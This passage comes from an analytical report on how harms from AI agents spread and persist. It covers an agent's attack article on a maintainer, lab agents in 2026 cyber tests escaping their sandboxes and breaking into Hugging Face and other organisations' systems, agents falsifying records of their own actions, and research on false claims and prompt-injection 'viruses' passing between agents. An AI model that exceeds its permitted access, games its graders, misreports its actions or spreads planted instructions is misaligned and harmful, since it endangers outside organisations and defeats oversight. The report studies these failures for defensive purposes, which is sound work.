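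When Ars retracted the story, its statement that the story "did not meet our standards" led some people to doubt the whole incident, so Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and explain exactly what was wrong with it. He still thought the system had worked, because Ars had a reputation to protect and readers knew whom to blame. The agent's operator was anonymous, so nobody could put the same pressure on them.

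Other accounts made different errors. atoms.dev's *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (14 February 2026) wrongly describes the agent as Shambaugh's own personal assistant and says it published the attack on his blog. Slashdot's headline, *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*, is misleading because blackmail involves a threat and the agent had only published its accusations. The headline may come from Shambaugh's post, which discussed blackmail by AI agents as a danger.

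A message therefore spreads differently from a faulty software update. Each computer that downloads an update receives the same file, but people can change a story when they retell it. Taking down the agent's article would not have corrected Ars's invented quotations, and Ars's note did not correct atoms.dev.

### Why nobody can revoke a message

A leaked key stops working once the service that accepts it starts rejecting it, but a message can cause harm without relying on such a service. For example, a charity that reads a false endorsement can act on it without anyone's permission.

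| | Leaked key | Email | Web article |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen for it to cause harm | A service accepts it | Someone reads it | Someone reads it |
| What the owner or sender can do afterwards | Revoke it | Send a correction | Delete it or correct it |
| What can remain | Data that an intruder has already taken | The original email and any forwarded copies | Archived copies, quotations and what readers believe |

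Email is especially hard to take back because the sender's mail server passes a copy to the recipient's server, which usually belongs to another organisation, and the sender has no authority over that copy. Some workplace email systems have a recall command, but it generally works only if both mailboxes are in the same organisation's system. Elsewhere, the request may do nothing or arrive as a second email, which can draw attention to the first. Even when a recall works, the recipient may already have read the message. The "undo" button in some email programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it.

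An article is easier to withdraw than an email, since people usually read it on the publisher's site. Ars could stop most people from reading its story by replacing the page. But an internet archive had already saved the original, and Shambaugh linked to it so that people could see the invented quotations. He also asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The subject of a false article may need a copy to prove what it said, unlike the owner of a leaked key, who wants every copy to stop working.

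### How far a correction reaches

A correction helps only the people who see it and believe it. The number of people still misled is

still misled = R × (1 − c × p) + F

where R is the number of people who read and believed the original, c is the share of them who see the correction, p is the share of those it convinces, and F is the number who believed a forwarded copy and never receive the correction.

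Suppose an agent emails a false claim to 1,000 people, and 600 read and believe it. Sixty of them each forward it to two colleagues, so another 120 people believe it. The agent's operator then sends a correction to the original 1,000. If 40% of the 600 read the correction and three quarters of those accept it, 180 people change their minds. That leaves 540 people still misled, made up of 420 original readers and all 120 colleagues.

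Improving the correction's wording would help less than getting it to more readers. In this invented example, a correction that convinced everyone who read it would still leave 480 of the 600 original readers misled. If all 600 read the correction as first worded, 270 would still be misled.

None of these quantities is known for the agent's article about Shambaugh. According to Slashdot, he wrote on LinkedIn that people had read his reply more than 150,000 times, but there is no comparable figure for the article. Many people probably learned of the article from his reply, so the correction may well have reached more people than the original. It may also have brought the article new readers.

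About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article instead of to his reply or the full discussion. This suggests that a correction works better when people see it together with the claim. The evidence is weak because his count was informal and people who shared the article directly may already have agreed with it. Some commenters may also have known all the facts and disliked the project's rule.

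Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond. He had recognised that an AI agent had written the article, knew how such agents worked, and could spend hours on a reply the same day. Someone who discovered a similar article months later, after losing a job offer, would find it much harder to respond.

Corrections also have to reach software that people use to look things up. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version. His blog blocked AI tools from collecting its text, and he couldn't work out how to turn the block off, so a chatbot might have had access to the accusation but not his answer. He asked several chatbots about the incident, but their safety filters often ended the conversation, so he largely couldn't find out what an employer would be told.

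### Small harms to many people and a larger harm to one

Most unwanted emails do little harm. If each of the 157 acts of kindness was an email that took one person a minute to read and delete, they wasted about two hours and 40 minutes in total. Binksmith called the wasted time "pretty minimal", and by that measure he was right. Willison objected that the organisers had let software take strangers' time without a human deciding it was worth taking. His objection grows stronger with the number of agents, because a thousand similar projects could fill the same well-known programmers' inboxes every day.

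The emails caused a small annoyance to many people, while the article harmed one man rather than its readers. The damage to his reputation grew with each reader who believed it. If we measured both cases by the number of people reached, we would miss this difference.

Neither case shows how common such messages are or how much harm they usually do, because both became widely known through people who could attract attention.

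### How far a person directed the agent

It is also uncertain whether the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He explains the evidence behind these estimates.

The agent worked day and night, and it researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have. Its style also differed from the operator's. On the other hand, the operator was anonymous, could have sent the agent instructions at any point, and came forward only after six days. The operator denied directing the attack. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the rest of the statement suggests "did" was a slip for "didn't".

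The agent's settings contained no instruction to attack anyone. They described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". The settings also invited the agent to edit them, so it is unclear who wrote which lines.

Whether the agent or its operator chose to publish the article makes little difference to Shambaugh's reputation, but it matters more for preventing another one. If the agent acted alone, requiring the operator's approval before publication might have stopped it, provided the operator read the draft. If the operator ordered the attack, an approval step would have changed nothing, and the article would have done just as much damage even though the agent was less autonomous.

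## Laboratory agents that reached other organisations' systems in 2026

Shambaugh never learned who ran the agent that attacked him. In the summer of 2026, two large AI companies and a British government institute found that agents they were running had targeted outsiders, in most cases by entering other organisations' systems. The agents got in mainly through exposed credentials and software weaknesses.

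Most of these agents were taking security tests. In these tests, a laboratory gives an agent a practice target to break into, and often switches off the safeguards used in its released products to find out what the model could do without them. These events show how far an agent's actions can reach and how long the effects can last after it has stopped. They don't show how often ordinary coding agents reach other organisations' systems, because those agents have different tasks and permissions.

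### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the released version, also took part.

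METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

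Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had checked that its published software was clean. If agents had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it could have received the altered version.

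Lacsina, in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*, reported that agents had used exposed credentials to reach four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI later described two further intrusions in more detail. From 9 to 13 July, agents stored files in an account belonging to a customer of a company it calls "Organization 1". They also took over an application that a customer of the hosting company Modal had left open, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of the account. In both cases the agents affected a customer more directly than the company providing the service.

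| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run have reached the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity at about the same time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
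| 8 July | Agents in the new tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
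| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because responders worked out that agents were leaving messages for one another and using the software store to move through the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the importance of the messages even after the clean-up of 5 July.

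Neither company could explain the attack alone. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It was not until 20 July that OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response.

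METR's evidence has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. METR did not check OpenAI's report. The count of agents is therefore fairly independent, but the account of how OpenAI discovered the attack and cleaned up after it comes mostly from the company.

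### Three organisations and a published package

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the real systems of one of three outside organisations. Four of the six runs entered the same organisation's systems.

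A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, left Claude with internet access, so Claude did not break out as OpenAI's agents had. Claude had been told that it had no access, so it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise, at least at first.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the systems as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

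In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent out the company's credentials, and Claude used them to enter more of the company's systems.

Claude had not chosen this company as a target. The attack affected whoever installed the package, so its reach depended on how many other people's computers installed it in the hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. If the package had stayed up for a day, many more systems might have installed it.

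The count of three organisations includes the security company because Claude entered its systems, but it excludes the 14 other systems that ran the package. Those systems might have belonged to anywhere from one to 14 organisations. The agents' reach therefore depends on whether we count only the organisations they entered or everyone whose computer ran their code.

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Counting all 9,000 as victims would exaggerate the harm, since a scan may leave only a few lines in a log. Later in the run, the model concluded that the application was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

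The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about their surroundings. That explains why the attacks began, but it explains less convincingly why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. The distinction matters little to the affected companies, which have to replace their credentials either way. Anthropic's account is self-reported, though at the time it was discussing an independent review with METR.

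### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two practice networks. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

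The most serious case was an attempt to put malicious code into a public open-source project. An agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Like the agent that attacked Shambaugh, this one targeted a person who decides what goes into software that other people use. If the maintainer had approved the code, it could have spread to those users' systems.

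Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, which makes the large gap between these rates less informative. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

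AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, although some actions had a limited effect. In several cases, it writes, harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. For example, a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI does not attribute the lack of harm to strong technical barriers.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. Such a system might have caught the first action three days earlier.

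AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 (about one in 12) is not directly comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500). AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only entries into real systems. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means. Neither rate is an estimate for everyday use, where the filters are on and agents are seldom asked to attack anything.

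### An Australian portal and Indian business records

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* lists the Australian breach among the well-known cases of agents escaping their tests.

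Going by the months alone, notice came between nine and 17 weeks after the access. OpenAI knew of the access for only part of that time. Even an incomplete warning would have had some value, because the government could not check its own systems for this access until it knew about it, though a company may need time to establish what its agent did before it can write a useful warning. Only an investigation can establish whether an agent that accessed a health insurance portal also copied anyone's records.

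On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a critical advisory about AI agents. AI companies had told it that agents in research and testing had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential business records, some containing personal data. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the access. Each learned of it because the company behind the model had reviewed its own records.

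Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* pointed out that CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the organisations, or say how many organisations or records were involved. The reach therefore cannot be calculated, and the same event could be counted twice, because an unnamed Indian company could already be included in another disclosure by OpenAI or Anthropic.

An unnamed senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of the affected organisations were in IT and financial services. In one case, the official said, agents working with information from an American company reached an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did back-office work for that company. The Noida firm was exposed through its customer, so it might have had no reason to expect an AI test.

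The official called the damage "relatively limited" because the AI companies had found the activity and warned the government in time. The assessment was preliminary, and the agents had already read confidential records, but the official presumably knew details that the public doesn't, and no published evidence points to serious damage. The advisory's "critical" rating doesn't measure that damage, since it also covered criminals who were deliberately using AI tools against Indian organisations.

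*Cyber Suraksha*, a website run by India's securities regulator, SEBI, lists a further CERT-In advisory, dated 5 November, on AI-driven attacks against banks, insurers and other financial firms. The advisory's title attributes the attacks to a threat actor called "Crafty Falcon", so it appears to concern deliberate attackers rather than laboratory agents.

### How long the victims went without knowing

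The table compares the delays. Dashes mark missing details.

| Events | First action | End of the run | Discovery | Notification | Parties affected | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internet access on 8 July, break-in from 11 July | Many runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Credentials and internal data obtained, four private repositories copied |
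| Anthropic's tests | April at the earliest | — | 24 July | 27 July | Three organisations entered, 15 systems ran the package | Credentials obtained, access to several hundred rows of data |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | — | August | September | Australian government | — |
| Indian organisations | — | — | — | By 15 October | — | Confidential and personal records read, "relatively limited" damage |
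| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its account | GitHub, some of its users and others | No resulting harm found |

Incidents were detected soonest where somebody was monitoring the systems. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, and AISI noticed its agents' activity on the fourth day. Nobody was monitoring Anthropic's tests, so at least one incident went unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic searched its records, it found all three incidents by the following day. The records already existed, so an earlier search would probably have found the April incidents just as quickly.

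How much an agent disturbs a system probably also affects how soon the victim notices it. Hundreds of agents taking thousands of actions over a weekend are easier to notice than one agent that logs in with a valid password and reads a few records. An incident with a small reach may therefore last longer. The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so the true delays may be longer than those listed.

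If a laboratory waits too long to tell a company that an agent entered its systems, the company may already have deleted the relevant logs. For example, if the agent entered on 15 April and the laboratory told the company on 27 July, 103 days later, a company that deletes its logs after 90 days could no longer check what the agent did. It would have to rely on the laboratory's transcripts. The New Indian Express reports that CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days, which would be enough in this example.

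### What ending a run did not end

A run ends when the agent finishes, reaches a limit or is stopped. The agent then takes no new actions, but software, data and credentials from the run can remain in places the laboratory doesn't control.

Removing the malicious package from PyPI prevented new downloads but did not remove it from the 15 systems that had already run it, just as CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its file did not repair the computers that had crashed. A scanner that deletes each package after checking it would quickly delete its copy, but by then the security company's credentials had already been sent out.

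Planted software can also run after the agent that planted it has stopped. During the July tests, agents replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's internal software store with their own version. Any test machine that later requested the program could have received and run the replacement, even days after the agent had stopped. OpenAI had to check whether this had happened and found no evidence that it had.

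Some of the copied data may be impossible to take back. Agents downloaded Hugging Face's private repositories, and one copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have downloaded them.

The laboratory's records may hold further copies of the victims' data, because a transcript can include whatever the agent read. Deleting the transcripts immediately would protect that data but destroy the best evidence of what the agent took. Anthropic could identify its incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. OpenAI preserved the files in the Organization 1 account when it removed them from public view, and found Hugging Face's credentials among them.

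Credentials keep working after a run unless somebody revokes them. CERT-In found that agents had recovered the same exposed credential more than once and used it in separate operations, according to The New Indian Express. Stopping the first agent would not have kept the next one from finding the credential, because it was still in the same place.

OpenAI had a similar problem in its own systems. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different research model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage. They used the keys to create new administrator credentials and regain control of the software store. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need a permanent foothold, since they could create new credentials at any time. Revoking individual administrator credentials would not have kept the agents out while the underlying key still worked.

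AISI stopped the runs in less than an hour. It then worked with GitHub to remove the material its agents had left in public and to notify the users whom an agent had contacted.

Finding out what happened may be the victims' longest job. Hugging Face closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Three days after the attack ended, the company was still checking whether the agents had reached any partner's or customer's data.

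Hugging Face used AI agents to go through its log of the attack in hours, a job that usually takes days. Its first attempt failed because leading commercial models refused the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish a company studying an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers instead.

It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so the response reached many people whom the agents may never have affected. To take an invented figure, if 50,000 users each spent five minutes on this, they would use more than 4,000 hours in total. Even a quick precaution can take many hours overall when a company can't yet say which users are safe.

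The amount of work depends more on what an agent could have taken than on what it took. If an agent used a stolen password, the company has to examine everything the password opened, even if the agent read only one record. CERT-In advises organisations to treat their systems as compromised until an investigation has cleared them. Indian organisations must also report an incident within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV. If an organisation hadn't detected the access, a message from an AI company could start the six-hour period months after the agent had stopped.

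None of this can begin until someone at the affected organisation receives the warning. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, any credentials Claude had obtained from the organisation that Anthropic could not reach might still have worked.

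## Experiments on errors and instructions passing between agents

The laboratories' investigations revealed much about what their agents did to other organisations, but less about how one agent influenced another. Experiments are better suited to that question because a researcher can connect several agents, give one a false statement and count how many others come to rely on it.

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or files. A company might use one to write software, with one agent planning, another coding and a third testing. If the planner names the wrong database, the other two may build on the mistake even though no one has attacked the system.

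### Errors without an attacker

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), three agents debated a question for up to five turns. Some of them first read a false passage about the question, without being told it might be wrong. When one agent had read the passage, it gave the wrong answer the passage was meant to induce in the first turn of 30 to 64% of debates, depending on the model and task. Other agents switched to its answer an average of 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for the answer of an agent that had not read the passage. The misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, though it was no more persuasive in any one disagreement.

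Becker and colleagues compared debate with the majority answer from three copies of the model answering separately. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this baseline, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate when decided by vote. With two or three misinformed agents, debate often helped, by up to 24 points when decided by vote. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points. The debates used only passages that two AI judges had rated as misleading, so the average false passage would probably do less damage.

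Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an error in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by giving the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. The frameworks connected their agents in a chain, in a star around a central agent, or in a mesh where agents broadcast to one another. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some systems where an agent was assigned to review the work. The error moved along a chain one agent at a time but spread through a mesh in at most three message steps.

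In the two star-shaped systems, an error that began with the central agent reached all the agents, while one that began with an outer agent reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

The notice was in the first agent's instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust, so the experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake gets started. Once agents adopted the error, they rarely dropped it. In the model Xie and colleagues fitted to their results, the chance of recovery in each round was at most 2.5%. Xie and colleagues also tested a program that checks each statement in a message against statements it has already confirmed and sends back any that conflict. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

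### Why a second source helps

Two studies appear to disagree about which layout best resists errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that faulty agents reduced accuracy by about 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat group and 23.7 in a line. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in the messages between agents and found that a flat group completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for a hierarchy and 3.3% for a line.

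The likely explanation is the number of sources the later agents had. In the 2024 hierarchy, a senior agent compared several answers to the same question. In the 2026 hierarchy, evidence could reach the agents that needed it by only one route, while the flat group also had a direct route. The second route did not make the remaining errors easier to notice. In the flat group, 51.6% of failures were silent, compared with about 18% in the other two layouts.

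*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that in groups of 12 agents, the choice of model determined whether the group accepted a false claim. Groups using either of two small models did so in every layout tested, while those using four other models rejected the false claims. The title is too broad as a general rule, because in a star layout the share of affected agents ranged from about 10% to 100% depending on where the claim started. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), which models how errors spread in six workflows, also finds that the result depends on where the error enters and which agent's output people use.

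### False claims that outlast their source

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six agents in which only one was instructed to promote a false claim. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds in one of three layouts. Each kept a private memory and could search a simulated web, where the promoter and any agent that accepted the claim published articles supporting it. The experiments used 540 invented claims and ten models.

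When asked directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, the share of the five agents that accepted a claim ranged from 33.7 to 96.0%, depending on the model and layout. The average across layouts was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. For most models, the layout affected how fast a claim spread more than the final share of agents that accepted it.

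These figures don't show how far the five agents convinced one another. All of them could find the promoter's articles by searching, and acceptance stayed high even when the other agents published nothing, so the promoter may have reached most of them directly. The claims were also about invented things that the original web pages did not mention, so an agent that tried to check a claim would have found little to contradict it.

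The false beliefs lasted after the promoter stopped. In tests with two smaller models, Yu and colleagues removed the promoter at round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Acceptance at round 10 was within 0.8 points of its earlier level. They also compared several remedies in a fully connected group of agents.

| Remedy | Share of agents accepting the claim at the end |
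|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Remind agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Publish articles refuting the claim after it has spread | 57.1% |
| Send every agent a correction after it has spread | 27.8% |

A correction worked best when it was sent to every agent rather than left for them to find. Even then, more than a quarter of the agents accepted the claim.

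### The reproduction number

An experiment with six agents cannot show whether an error would keep spreading among thousands, because there are soon no new agents for the error to reach. Epidemiologists study spread using the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of others that each affected individual goes on to affect. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies R to agents. In the simplest case, R is the number of agents that an affected agent passes material to, multiplied by the chance that each of them adopts it. If an agent writes to four others and each has a 20% chance of adopting the error, R is 0.8.

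Suppose an action first reaches N recipients. They pass the effect to N × R others, who pass it to N × R², and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total, including the first N, is

total = N + NR + NR² + … = N / (1 − R)

With N of 100, the total is 125 when R is 0.2, 500 when R is 0.8, and 2,000 when R is 0.95. Because the total rises steeply as R approaches 1, small changes in how readily agents adopt an error can change it greatly. If a warning halved the chance of adoption in the example above, R would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the total from 500 to about 167.

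When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because early spread does not die out on average. At an R of 1.2, the first 100 recipients grow to a total of about 990 after five more rounds. Only the size of the connected population or an intervention limits the total. The injury in the Cruise crash, by contrast, had an R of 0.

### Instructions written to be copied

Early experiments on longer chains used material that researchers had designed to make agents copy it. In *Agent Smith* (2024), an altered image spread through a simulated population of up to one million agents. The number of conversation rounds needed to spread it grew with the logarithm of the population, so going from a thousand agents to a million would about double the number of rounds. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), text entered through a document, email or web page and then passed between connected agents. *Share-Borne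 AI Virus* (2026) describes a demonstration in which email assistants spread such text because they automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would persuade one another to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one test, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, so an idea had to survive in their files through as many as ten handovers. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans, and the researchers used a model to refine the wording until it spread well.

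Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Giving agents a coding task also slowed the spread, mainly because affected agents focused on the task and failed to pass the idea on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an idea tends to keep growing if each affected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on at a meeting. This is equivalent to an R above 1. Agents that had copied the instructions into their main settings file passed them on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would give an R of 1.1.

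*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a direct measurement of R. Its larger simulations had 30 assistants, each working for a different user. The assistants could not message each other and were connected only by the documents their users exchanged. The researchers gave three assistants a document with hidden instructions and ran the simulation for up to 60 time steps. The instructions reached 60 to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100% of those running two other models. Each assistant affected early passed the instructions to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and R fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

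The main version of this attack relied on an outside service to keep the instructions intact, so restricting which websites assistants can contact would block it. A filter that checked whether new entries in an assistant's memory came from someone other than its user caught every affected entry, but also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

### What one value of R leaves out

Agents have very unequal numbers of connections. In the simulations with 30 assistants, 53% of those affected passed the instructions to nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Suppose 90 agents in a group of 100 would pass an error to nobody and the other ten would each pass it to eight. The average for the whole group is 0.8, so the error would tend to die out if it were equally likely to reach every agent. But the well-connected agents may also read more, and if they make up a quarter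 of the agents that the error reaches, R is 2.

The formula also treats each contact as a separate chance to spread the error to a new agent, but in a small team many messages go to agents that already have it. Repeated contact can also make adoption more likely. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt a claim as more of its peers endorsed it. The first few endorsements had little effect, but past a threshold the chance rose sharply. Claims therefore spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts also talk to each other, than in random ones. Once a group agreed on a claim, it was much harder to remove than it had been to establish.

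R can change during the spread because agents change their behaviour. In the paired meetings, agents that had received a warning often persuaded affected agents to delete the instructions. The ideas also changed as agents retold them in their own words, and some kept spreading after losing most of their original meaning.

R also does not measure persistence. In the simulations with 30 assistants, one document directly affected 14 of them over 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended the spread, because its user could have asked it to read the same document again.

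### From simulations to deployed systems

Many parts of these simulations are realistic, but the way they are combined is less so. Companies can build on the same frameworks and models, and many assistants now have a memory and access to shared files. However, most of the simulated groups had between three and 30 agents running the same model, whereas agents on the open internet run many different models, some of which may stop an error that others pass on. Researchers also chose or refined much of the material to mislead agents, and the simulations included nobody who could notice that something was wrong. On the other hand, a deployed agent may have far more contacts than a simulated one.

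Wu and colleagues tested one step of the process in 20 scenarios. Agents took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of tasks when they had to continue a harmful course of action that another model had begun. Each model ran each scenario only once per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test shows that agents can readily continue harmful actions they would rarely start. Wu and colleagues note that it does not demonstrate an outbreak, because the agents did not pass anything on.

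Evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggests that instructions spread less easily in a more realistic setting. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of the site, where the method that had worked in private conversations failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instructions. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea but no evidence that any had been very successful.

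*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers. Agents could therefore have encountered such instructions, but the count doesn't show that they obeyed or copied them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that humans had bypassed the site's checks to run large campaigns of this kind, so many similar posts may have come from a few people rather than from agents copying one another.

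Errors and methods have nevertheless passed between agents outside controlled experiments. In the AI Village, one agent falsely claimed that a charity had endorsed its tool, and the claim spread to the other agents. On a larger scale, the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information on a message board. Wu and colleagues also describe about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions.

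These cases do not include a documented chain in which one organisation's agents affect another's, which then affect a third's. It is also unclear how so many agents found the same message board. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have used a hidden connection, received the same information with their tasks or discovered the board independently. If they discovered it independently, counting each new arrival as a case of spread would overestimate R. To estimate R in a deployed system, a company would need records of what each agent read before adopting an error and which agents later read what it wrote.

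## Which assumptions of the driving levels the cases break

The table compares the vehicle cases with the software agent cases. "None known" means that nobody has published evidence of the effect, though it may still have occurred.

| Case | Reach | Propagation | Persistence | What people could reverse | Worst known harm to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, 2023 | One pedestrian | None | Injuries outlasted the crash | Nothing | Serious injuries |
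| Jeep flaw, 2015 | 1.4 million vehicles exposed | None known | Two years or more in some vehicles | The flaw, with new software | None reported |
| CrowdStrike file, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | To people who relied on the computers | Hours to ten days for nearly all | The crashes, but not the lost time | Not established |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Up to 829 robotaxis and nearby traffic | To emergency crews and people waiting for them | Until the next day in most areas | The blockages, but not the delays | A 40-minute ambulance delay |
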